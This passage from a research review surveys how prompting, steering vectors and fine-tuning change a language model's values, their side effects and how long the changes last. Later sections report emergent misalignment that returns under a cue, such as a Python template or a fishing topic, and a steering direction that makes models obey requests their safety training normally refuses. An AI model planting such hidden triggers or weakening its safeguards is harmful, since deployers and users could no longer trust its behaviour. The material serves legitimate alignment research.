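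There is also some direct evidence that the effects of weight changes generalise more widely than those of steering vectors. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, used narrow data to fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracted one weight change from the other. Adding the result to a model changed traits such as sycophancy, and these effects often carried over to new situations better than those of activation steering. This helps when the developer wants the trait in those situations. But if the two sets of training data differ in more than the target behaviour, unwanted traits could also carry over more widely.

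## Changing one value and moving the others

If a developer makes a model more benevolent and it also becomes less interested in power, the second change could be a side effect, or it could be part of what valuing benevolence means. When steering damages a model's arithmetic, the damage is clearly a side effect. To decide which changes in values count as side effects, researchers need an account of how values normally relate to each other.

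### Schwartz's circle of values

The usual choice is the theory of basic human values, which Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The table follows the order of the circle, and the last row is next to the first:

| Group | Values | Common concern |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independence and novelty |
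| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | One's own success and control |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Safety, custom and rules |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of close people, and of everyone and nature |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Someone who cares a lot about benevolence will therefore tend to care about universalism too and to care less about power.

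Language researchers often use a finer version with 20 values, which divides benevolence into caring and dependability, for example. If the 20 values are evenly spaced, each step around the circle is 18 degrees, and the expected relation between two values is

expected relation = cos(18° × steps between them)

On the circle of values, caring is one step from universal concern for others (0.95), five from tradition (0) and ten from dominance over people (−1). These numbers are idealised. Even people's questionnaire answers fit the circle only approximately, as Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Geometry*.

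### Two baselines

One way to score a change in values is to count any change in a value other than the target as a side effect. Another is to count only departures from the pattern of change seen in people.

Suppose that three interventions each raise caring by one point on a six-point scale. Suppose that when caring rises by one point in people, every other value changes by half its expected relation to caring. The circle gives the pattern of these changes but not their size, so the factor of a half is invented. The last two columns show the average distance from each baseline.

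| | Universal concern | Tradition | Dominance | Distance from no movement | Distance from human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pattern | +0.48 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Intervention A | +0.40 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Intervention B | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Intervention C | +0.40 | 0 | +0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

B has the smallest side effects when measured against the no-movement baseline, but the largest when measured against the human baseline. A and C have equal side effects against the no-movement baseline, although C makes the model both more caring and more domineering.

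The right baseline depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants a caring assistant that will still help someone compete for a promotion should want the model to value power as much as it did before. If the model has to play a benevolent person convincingly, the human pattern is the better baseline.

The human baseline is also harder to obtain. The circle describes which values tend to go together across people, not what happens when one person's values change. Psychologists have run experiments that try to change people's values. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review of them by Claudia Russo and colleagues, but none of the studies of language models below uses data from such experiments as its standard. The circle is also symmetric, so it can't describe pairs of behaviours that affect each other in opposite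 directions, as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty did under steering.

### Which steering vectors form a circle

In September 2026 Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering vectors for 20 values are related to each other as the circle predicts. For each value they took 200 questions, each with one answer expressing the value and one neutral about it. They built 20 vectors with each of seven methods, subtracted the average vector, and calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs. They computed the rank correlation between these similarities and the theoretical ones.

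Four of the methods derive the vector from the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. The other three train or estimate a vector that makes the right answer more likely. The table gives the correlation with the circle, followed by how much more often the model chose the answer with the target value, in percentage points.

| Method | Circle, Qwen3.5-9B base | Circle, Qwen3.5-9B instruct | Circle, Llama-3.1-8B base | Target gain, Qwen base | Target gain, Llama base |
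|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From activations* | | | | | |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| *From the desired output* | | | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
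| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| *Activations without steering* | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |

Only the vectors from activations matched the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues argue that this is because such a vector comes from the model's own representation of the value, whereas training can produce any direction that leads to the right answer. On Qwen, OPT changed the target about as much as the sparse autoencoder did, so OPT's poor match with the circle wasn't due to weak steering. On Llama the comparison is less even, because three of the four activation methods had more than twice the effect of any output-based method. The fourth, ODESteer, allows a fairer comparison because its effect was about as small as theirs, and it still reached 0.31.

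The match is moderate, since a rank correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks, and the activations already had some of the structure before steering. Some of the match may also come from the data, because most of the questions came from arguments that people had labelled with several values, so vectors for related values could share examples. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for difference-of-means vectors and from 0.22 to 0.12 for unsteered activations, but the gap between the two families of methods remained. Paraphrasing every question and answer had little effect on the difference-of-means result.

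Within a family, larger models matched the circle better. With difference-of-means vectors, the correlation rose from 0.25 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 0.46 in Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.13 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.41 in Gemma-3-12B. Size matters less across families, since Gemma-4-31B (0.38) scored below Qwen3.5-4B (0.41).

In the larger Qwen3.5 models, the vectors for related values were more similar and those for opposed values less similar. This is closer to the human pattern, but it could also mean that pushing a model towards one value changes more of its other values. That would need a direct test, because similarity between vectors predicted side effects only weakly in the measurements of 67 behaviours.

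Abootorabi and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of only one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Instruction tuning weakened the structure for every method, and the correlation for difference-of-means vectors fell by about half. This matters because people mostly use instruction-tuned models. Developers have less reason to expect values in a chat model to move together as they do in people than the results for base models suggest.

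### Do compatible values rise and opposed values fall?

The same researchers also tested behaviour by steering towards each value in turn and checking how often the model chose the value-expressing answer on held-out questions about the other 19. They grouped the 380 results by distance around the circle and scored how steadily the effect declined from neighbours to opposites, where 1 is a perfectly steady decline. Vectors from activations scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. The methods based on the output scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama, where they tended to promote opposed values more than neighbouring ones.

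Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering with the better vectors raises compatible values and suppresses opposed ones. But their scores show only relative changes, because they first subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each measured value. Suppose a caring vector raises universal concern by 6 points, tradition by 4 and dominance by 2. Subtracting the average of 4 leaves +2, 0 and −2, so dominance appears to fall although it rose. Something similar could easily have happened in this study, because the alternative answers were neutral, so a vector that made the model prefer value-laden answers in general would raise every raw score.

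The adjustment is reasonable for testing the pattern, but it removes the information needed for the no-movement baseline. Each value has 200 questions, with a tenth held back for testing, so each of the 380 results is based on about 20 questions, and one changed answer moves it by 5 points. Averages over many pairs are more reliable than the result for any single pair.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

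Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained models to change one value while keeping the others fixed. They wrote 594 short statements that express Schwartz's ten values, such as one about setting high standards and working hard to meet them, and asked each model to rate every statement from 1 to 6. They then replaced the model's ratings for one target value with 1, kept its ratings for the other nine, and fine-tuned a LoRA of rank 256 on these ratings. They repeated this for each value on three models.

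The table shows the average change on statements held back from training. Changes in other values are absolute, so rises and falls both count. The last three columns show a shift in moral verdicts, explained below.

| Model | Drop in target rating | Movement of other values | Verdicts, survey fine-tuning | Verdicts, DPO | Verdicts, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 5.1 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
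| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 10.6 | −3.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.57 | 0.18 | 18.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

For every point that the target fell, other values moved by 0.07 points on Qwen and 0.23 on Llama. Fine-tuning can therefore change one value on a survey and leave the others nearly unchanged, at least when the training data also specify what the others should be. This doesn't show how the others would have moved if the data had covered only the target, as in most fine-tuning.

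Some of the remaining movement is probably unrelated to links between values. On Falcon, training failed to lower hedonism, yet the other nine values still moved by 0.24 points, not far below the average of 0.31. Because the figures combine rises and falls across nine values, they also can't show whether lowering benevolence raised power.

Nie and colleagues next tested moral judgements, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with its central value and with the verdicts that people high and low in that value would give. The measure compares the fine-tuned model with one trained on unchanged ratings:

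shift = change in "low" verdict − change in "high" verdict + ½ × change in the third verdict

If the "low" verdict rises from 20% to 35%, the "high" verdict falls from 60% to 40%, and the third rises from 20% to 25%, the shift is 15 + 20 + 2.5 = 37.5 out of a possible 200.

Fine-tuning on a survey moved the verdicts in the intended direction on all three models, but the effect varied by value. Lowering security shifted Qwen's verdicts by 60.7. Lowering conformity shifted verdicts slightly the wrong way on every model, although the survey ratings had fallen by 1.9 to 3.1 points. This seems to be partly because of the wording, since most statements about conformity described restraint. When GPT-4o rewrote them as things a person actively does, verdicts on all three models shifted in the intended direction, by 2.0 to 3.6.

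Each model judged only posts about its own target value, so these verdicts measure the effect on that value, not side effects on others. They also can't separate a change in the target from a change in a neighbouring or opposing value. In one post, someone refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend because it might put their own finances at risk. A model should be more critical of the refusal if it cares less about security or more about benevolence.

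The MACHIAVELLI games come closer to a side-effect test. In these text adventures, the model chooses actions to earn points, and the actions are labelled for power-seeking and ethical violations. Lowering achievement reduced all three models' game scores, by 3.1 to 9.6, and their violations, by 0.5 to 5.0. This fits the human pattern if power, the neighbour of achievement, fell too. But power-seeking fell in only two of the models, and a model that tries less hard to win may also have fewer occasions to cheat.

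Lowering power itself had no consistent effect on the games' power measure, which didn't change on Qwen, rose by 5.5 on Llama and fell by 1.7 on Falcon. Nie and colleagues point out that their survey statements describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games record harmful power-seeking. Fine-tuning had little effect on general ability, lowering scores on the MMLU knowledge test by 1.3 to 2.3 points.

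### Asking for a value in the prompt

One way to change a value is to name it in the prompt. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, gave Wizard-Vicuna-13B, a model without the usual safety training, 1,000 short conversations to continue. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other also asked that the response align with a named value. A classifier then checked whether the value was present. Their score, from 0 to 1, rises when replies add or keep the value and falls when they lose or lack it.

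Naming the value raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction gained the most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity the least, from 0.44 to 0.54. The classifier's average F1 score on its own test set was 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

Abbo and Belpaeme did not measure the effect on the other nine values but suggest doing so in future work. They had 1,000 replies for each of the ten values, and the classifier can score any reply for any value, so running it on the same replies would fill a ten-by-ten table.

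In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how values interact when a prompt requests several at once. They asked ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to answer as someone who strongly or slightly held or rejected particular values. Another model ranked each answer against reference texts to measure how strongly it expressed a value. Requests for two similar values had almost additive effects. With opposed values, models tended to favour one over the other. When the prompt asked for strong universalism but strong rejection of benevolence, a similar value, universalism usually prevailed and benevolence ended up near neutral.

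These results fit the circle, but every value involved was a target. They therefore show what happens when requests conflict, but not whether asking for benevolence alone reduces power. Kim and colleagues also tried activation steering and found that it gave only limited control. That result also concerns efficacy, and weak control doesn't imply small side effects.

Kang and colleagues counted changes in other values under two methods. The first used role prompts, which gave the model a name, gender, job and personality type. The second multiplied one sparse-autoencoder feature by 100 at the words "your values". Out of 17 values, the role prompts changed an average of 14.6 on Gemma-2B and 7.7 on Llama3-8B, while the feature method changed an average of 4.3 on Gemma-2B and 4.2 on Llama3-8B.

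The comparison favours steering partly because giving a model a new job and personality should change many values. An instruction to hold one value would be a fairer comparison. Kang and colleagues also tested such instructions, but measured only their effect on the target value, not their side effects. Steering was better than the instructions at raising values on Gemma and lowering them on Llama, but worse at lowering values on Gemma and raising them on Llama. They nevertheless conclude that steering generally has the advantage once side effects are considered.

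Their study also gives less support to the human pattern. GPT-4o drew a diagram of which values should influence which, guided by Schwartz's theory. With role prompts on Gemma, 51% of the values expected to change under this diagram did so, but so did 60% of those expected to stay the same. A diagram fitted to the model's own answers did somewhat better, with 69% of the first group changing and 56% of the second. This is weak evidence against Schwartz's circle itself, because the 17 values included some that he doesn't list, such as social cynicism, and the test ignored whether a value rose or fell.

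### What prompted and unprompted values share

A model can express a value because a prompt asks it to or because training made it tend to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares these two causes inside several models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, once with a system prompt that named a value and once without. For each of the ten values, they computed one difference-of-means vector from the prompted answers and one from the unprompted answers. Each vector contrasts answers that expressed the value with answers that didn't.

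The two vectors for each value pointed in partly similar directions. Han and colleagues separated the direction the two shared from the direction in which they differed. The ten shared directions formed groups that matched Schwartz's four groups and fitted the circle better than chance, but the ten directions of difference did not. The human-like structure therefore seems to belong to what prompted and unprompted values share. It also persists in an instruction-tuned model, which is consistent with the weaker but positive correlations in *Steering Geometry*.

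For all ten values, the difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors pointed in a similar direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Adding that direction made models follow instructions more readily in tasks unrelated to values, including some instructions that their safety training would normally stop them from following. A vector built from prompted answers can therefore strengthen obedience along with the intended value, a side effect that a circle of values would not predict.

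The part unique to prompted vectors made them more effective. At a steering strength of 4, prompted vectors raised the target value's score on Schwartz's questionnaire by an average of 2.2 points out of 6 across five languages, compared with 1.7 for unprompted ones. After the researchers removed the overlap between the two, the prompted vectors still raised the score by 1.6 points and the unprompted ones by 0.5. Part of that advantage may reflect compliance with the questionnaire rather than a stronger value.

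### Why these results don't give a ranking

None of these studies used prompting, fine-tuning and steering to change the same values and then compared the effects on other values using the same tests. Nie and colleagues compared fine-tuning with steering, but they did not test prompting and reported how other values changed only for survey fine-tuning. The Big Five comparison on Gemma-2-2B included all three methods, but its tests of side effects covered only knowledge and social bias.

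Results from separate studies can't establish whether steering changes a value more reliably than fine-tuning does. In the MACHIAVELLI games, power-seeking and violations both rose when Han and colleagues steered towards power, while fine-tuning against power in another study gave mixed results. These results aren't directly comparable because the studies tried to shift the value in opposite directions and used different models. The fine-tuning data also described power in a more innocent sense than the games do.

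The measures of side effects are just as hard to combine. Fine-tuning moved other values by 0.18 to 0.56 rating points, sparse-autoencoder features changed about four values out of 17, and difference-of-means vectors produced a pattern that correlates with a circle. No formula converts between these measures. They also use different baselines, and the invented example shows that a method can score well against one baseline and badly against the other.

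A fair comparison would start from the same data. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (November 2026) does this for two of the methods, deriving its steering vectors and DPO-trained LoRAs from the same set of contrasting answers for each Schwartz value. Researchers would also need a prompt for each value, settings at which all three methods change the target value equally, and a table of the rise or fall in every other value. They could then score that table against both baselines.

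## How long the changes last

A change in behaviour can fade during a long conversation, outlast the prompt or vector that caused it, or survive further training. A method's effects can last in one of these respects but not in another. For example, a system prompt's influence can shrink as a conversation grows, even though the prompt is still there.

### Through a long conversation

An instruction competes for attention with everything that comes after it. To compute the next token, each attention head scores the earlier tokens and turns the scores into weights:

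weight of a token = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all tokens

The attention weights add up to 1, so each new token reduces the weight on the others. Suppose a system prompt has 20 tokens with a score of 2 each, and every token in the conversation has a score of 0. The prompt gets 42% of the attention after 200 tokens of conversation, but only 3% after 5,000. A model can compensate by scoring instructions higher. With a score of 6 per token, the prompt would still get 62% after 5,000 tokens. How quickly an instruction fades therefore depends on how highly the model has learned to score it.

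A model's earlier replies in a conversation also work much like examples in the prompt, so they reinforce an instruction when they follow it and weaken it when they don't.

In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had copies of an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, talk to each other and found significant drift from the assigned persona within eight rounds, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

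A newer test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared prompting and steering over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. It used five AxBench concepts and general follow-up questions that depended on the earlier conversation. The table shows the share of replies that both expressed the concept and stayed fluent.

| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
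| Difference-of-means steering | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, steering at several layers | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) | 93% | 80% |

CCS starts with a difference between averages and removes the parts that vary more across other concepts than within the target. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but the concept faded. With CCS, the share of replies containing the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline came from lost fluency. The ordinary vector failed because the model got stuck repeating text. Some repetition is normal as a conversation grows, so *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also measures it in unsteered conversations.

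With only five concepts, the gap between CCS and the prompt could easily change in another test. The steering also continued throughout these conversations, so the results show how well its effect holds up while the vector is applied, but not whether the effect would last after the vector is removed.

A character that comes from training can drift, just as a prompted one can. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the ordinary assistant persona of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged each model's activations while it acted as itself, and again while it played hundreds of other characters. The difference between the two averages is a direction, the assistant axis, which they used to measure how assistant-like a reply was.

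Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the tested models, which had no system prompt. There were 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI.

This movement depended more on the topic than on the number of turns. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the messages should have predicted the movement better. Returning to a practical question may therefore bring the model back. However, users' messages depend on the conversation so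 far, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of earlier ones.

Steering sometimes stops working partway through an answer, even when it is applied constantly. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to steer models off topic. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself 3.8% of the time with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often.

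### What remains when steering stops

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, but it can leave traces in a conversation, both in the text the model wrote while steered and in the key-value cache. For every token, each layer computes a key, which helps determine how much attention weight the token gets from later tokens, and a value, which is passed to them in proportion to that weight. Programs normally cache these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token.

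Suppose a developer steers only the first of two replies, using the frankness vector (2, 1) from the earlier example. The user asks about an essay, and the model answers that the argument is weak. Steering moves the residual stream at one token of this answer from (1, 3) to (3, 4). If the value in the next layer is the first number, the cache holds 3 instead of 1.

The developer then switches steering off, and the user asks whether to submit the essay. A token in the second reply gives the stored token 25% of its attention. What it receives depends on what the program has kept:

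| Before the second reply, the program | Frank text still in the conversation | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the text and the cache | Yes | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| keeps the text and recomputes the cache without steering | Yes | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| deletes the first reply and its cache | No | 0 |

Recomputing the cache without the steering vector removes the vector's direct effect, but the model's blunt reply stays in the context and may lead it to continue in the same manner. A new conversation starts with neither the old cache nor the reply.

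Each trace could plausibly carry a lasting effect. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. Later tokens attend to the edited cache, so the edit can influence the answer without further steering.

Prefix steering, which stops after one or a few tokens, provides evidence that brief steering can have a lasting effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* tested it on four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, and did less damage to general ability. In one example, a model steered only at the last token of the prompt began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The text alone could explain this, since a refusal naturally follows "Sorry". That explanation is less convincing for mathematics problems,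 where brief steering at the start affected the format of the final answer, even though the model wrote out its reasoning first. The paper does not establish whether the effect persists through altered activations or through the generated text.

Within a single pass through the layers, a steering vector's effect seems to depend on the vector staying in the residual stream. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment on a Qwen and a Llama model in which researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, this removed the effect on the task unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, so the layers in between had not quickly turned the vector into some other lasting change. The tasks were about words, though, and the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on later turns through the cache.

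The closest test of switching steering off between turns comes from Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards empathy in every combination of earlier and later turns, and people rated the replies from 1 to 5:

| Earlier turns | Later turns | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 3.08 |
| Unsteered | Steered | 3.16 |
| Steered | Unsteered | 3.37 |
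| Steered | Steered | 3.44 |

Steering only the earlier turns gave almost the same rating as steering throughout, which looks like strong persistence. Chebrolu and colleagues suggest that attention carries a behaviour forward once it has been activated. But none of the differences was statistically significant, with only 10 to 38 replies in each condition. An automatic measure also counts against their explanation, because the share of positive replies rose from 33% in the baseline to about 78% with steering throughout, and rose just as much with no steering at all.

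None of these experiments compares the first two rows of the essay example, which have the same steered text and differ only in whether the cache comes from steered activations. It is therefore unknown how much of any lasting effect comes from the text and how much comes from the cache.

A prompt can also leave traces after it is removed, especially in agents that keep notes between tasks. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports on an agent with a written description of its own character. Researchers edited the description to make the agent more inclined to act, and its score for this trait rose from 2.0 to 7.0. After they restored the original description, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained. The agent's stored memories are a likely cause, because they date from when the edited description was in use.

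### Why fine-tuning carries over to new conversations

A new conversation begins with an empty cache and no earlier text, but the model still uses the same fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning therefore affects even the first token of a conversation unrelated to the training data.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this directly. They took 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and ran each one and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts. They then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

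trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

These averages showed what the training had been about. One model, a Qwen2.5-7B, had been trained to give risky financial advice. When Minder and colleagues strengthened its trace by steering, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to the traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

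Such a constant trace resembles a steering vector that is always applied. When Minder and colleagues removed it, the models did worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to whatever all the training examples have in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

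### Trained character against contrary prompts

A lasting change should also hold when a user tries to undo it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared system prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning as ways to give Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B one of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. They then added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and tested whether a classifier could still identify the character from the answer.

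System prompts did badly, and models often went back to behaving like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning was the most robust on average. A judge model also rated the fine-tuned models' answers as more coherent than the steered models' answers in 78 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Part of this result follows from the test itself, because a system prompt is a request that a later request can cancel, while no request can remove a vector that the program keeps adding or a change in the weights. This robustness is a drawback when the change includes a side effect, because a user may be unable to stop a trained habit with a request that could stop a prompted one.

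In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the fine-tuned model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more". This measures how far earlier text can pull a trained character back. The classifier's F1 score depended on the amount of training:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

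After the first stage of training, models returned to the generic style of the earlier reply in the conversation more often than they did after the second. The second stage trained the model on 10,000 of its own reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself. This made the character considerably harder to dislodge, though the test didn't include prompted or steered models.

### Turning a prompt into training data

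The first stage of this training turns a prompt's temporary effect into a lasting change. Maiya and colleagues gave a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, a system prompt with about ten statements describing the character, and collected its answers to a set of questions. The smaller model answered the same questions without the prompt. The researchers then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.

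The method works because the instruction is missing from the training examples. Suppose a model answers frankly 80% of the time when instructed to and 20% of the time without the instruction. If a developer deletes the instruction and trains the model on the frank answers, the model can reduce its loss only by becoming more likely to answer frankly without being asked. If the instruction stays in the examples, the model already gives those answers a high probability and has little to learn.

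Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, prompted models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained them on those answers with the prompt still present. They discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a" so that the models would have something to learn. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time with the same prompt, and never with a prompt of similar form that asked for obvious or right answers. Training on another model's wrong answers raised the rate under the original prompt to 21.6%.

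A developer can also train on the probabilities from a prompted model instead of its finished answers. *DIAL* (2026) calculates a target for each next token from the same model with and without an instruction:

target ∝ (probability without)^(1−k) × (probability with)^k

The number k sets how strongly the model should follow the instruction. Suppose a frank word has a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.8 with it, and there is only one alternative. Its target probability is then 0.5 at k = 0.5, 0.8 at k = 1 and 0.98 at k = 2. A small adapter learns to steer the model towards these targets. The adapter receives the instruction separately, so the instruction doesn't have to be in the conversation, and a developer can still switch the effect off.

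Training a model on answers generated with a prompt can preserve the prompt's side effects as well as the intended behaviour. *Persona Non Grata* found that persona descriptions made several models comply with harmful requests more often. If such answers enter the training data, the model could learn to comply with harmful requests as well as adopt the persona, and continue to do so after the description is removed from the prompt.

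### Reversing emergent misalignment

Changes from fine-tuning last across conversations, but more training can reverse them, sometimes quickly. Stopping training early can prevent some cases of emergent misalignment. A corrective steering vector can also counteract it, without the weight changes that retraining makes.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Training the misaligned model on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps.

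The repair was less complete on a broader set of behaviours. All improved, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the model learned.

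Writing style may partly explain some quick repairs. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became aligned within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned even during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the second round made the model misaligned again, and the rapid repair largely disappeared. It is unclear whether a similar difference in style helped repair GPT-4o.

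### Misalignment that returns with a cue

A model can pass the usual tests after retraining and still misbehave when a question resembles its earlier training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. They asked it the eight standard questions from the original experiment, with and without a system prompt that required answers to be written inside a Python template. The template contained no mention of security or harm.

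After retraining on 10,000 harmless examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers without the template. With the template, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In one retrained model, all of the remaining misalignment was on two of the eight questions. In this experiment, retraining removed most of the misalignment even when the template was used.

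Misalignment under a cue was far more common when the training set mixed harmful and harmless examples. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat appeared aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers with the template were misaligned. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers without the template were misaligned, compared with 25.0% with it.

The cue for misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, but never to the same remark about a road trip.

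A possible explanation is that the weight changes from a training example have most effect on similar inputs. Harmless chat examples would then mainly correct the model's behaviour in ordinary chat, and more of the earlier change would remain for inputs that look like code.

These results also weaken one of the controls in the original experiment, in which models trained on insecure code with an educational purpose had seemed not to become broadly misaligned. When the prompt resembled the training examples, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time.

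### Steering written into the weights

Some forms of steering can become part of the weights, which makes it possible to test whether they survive ordinary training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found a direction d for short answers and changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

new W = W + a·d(dᵀW)

If d has length 1, this multiplies the part of W's output along d by 1 + a and leaves the part at right angles to d unchanged. With a = 0.5, for example, an output of 2 along d becomes 3. The method can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it can't create a new one, as adding a fixed vector can.

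Glass and colleagues then trained all the weights of five models, either on general example answers or with RLHF. The table shows the average length in tokens of answers to requests for a brief summary.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then example answers | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
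| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

Every edited model still gave shorter answers after RLHF. Training on example answers preserved the effect on the three Llama models, but reversed most of it on Qwen and all of it on SOLAR. The two kinds of training used different data, so the difference may not come from the method. RLHF also shortened the answers of unedited models, but only to 95.9 tokens on average, compared with 59.4 for the edited ones.

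The behaviour could return to normal while the edit stayed almost intact. Across all runs, including those with a second edit that made models refuse less often, later training restored at most 0.79% of what the edit had changed along the steering direction. The models had learned to produce the old behaviour in another way. The second edit lost much more of its effect when the example answers included a few refusals, about 0.1% of the data, so Glass and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to how strongly the later training opposes the edited behaviour. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed these reversals, so developers need to test the behaviour again after each round of training.

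## Ways to reduce side effects

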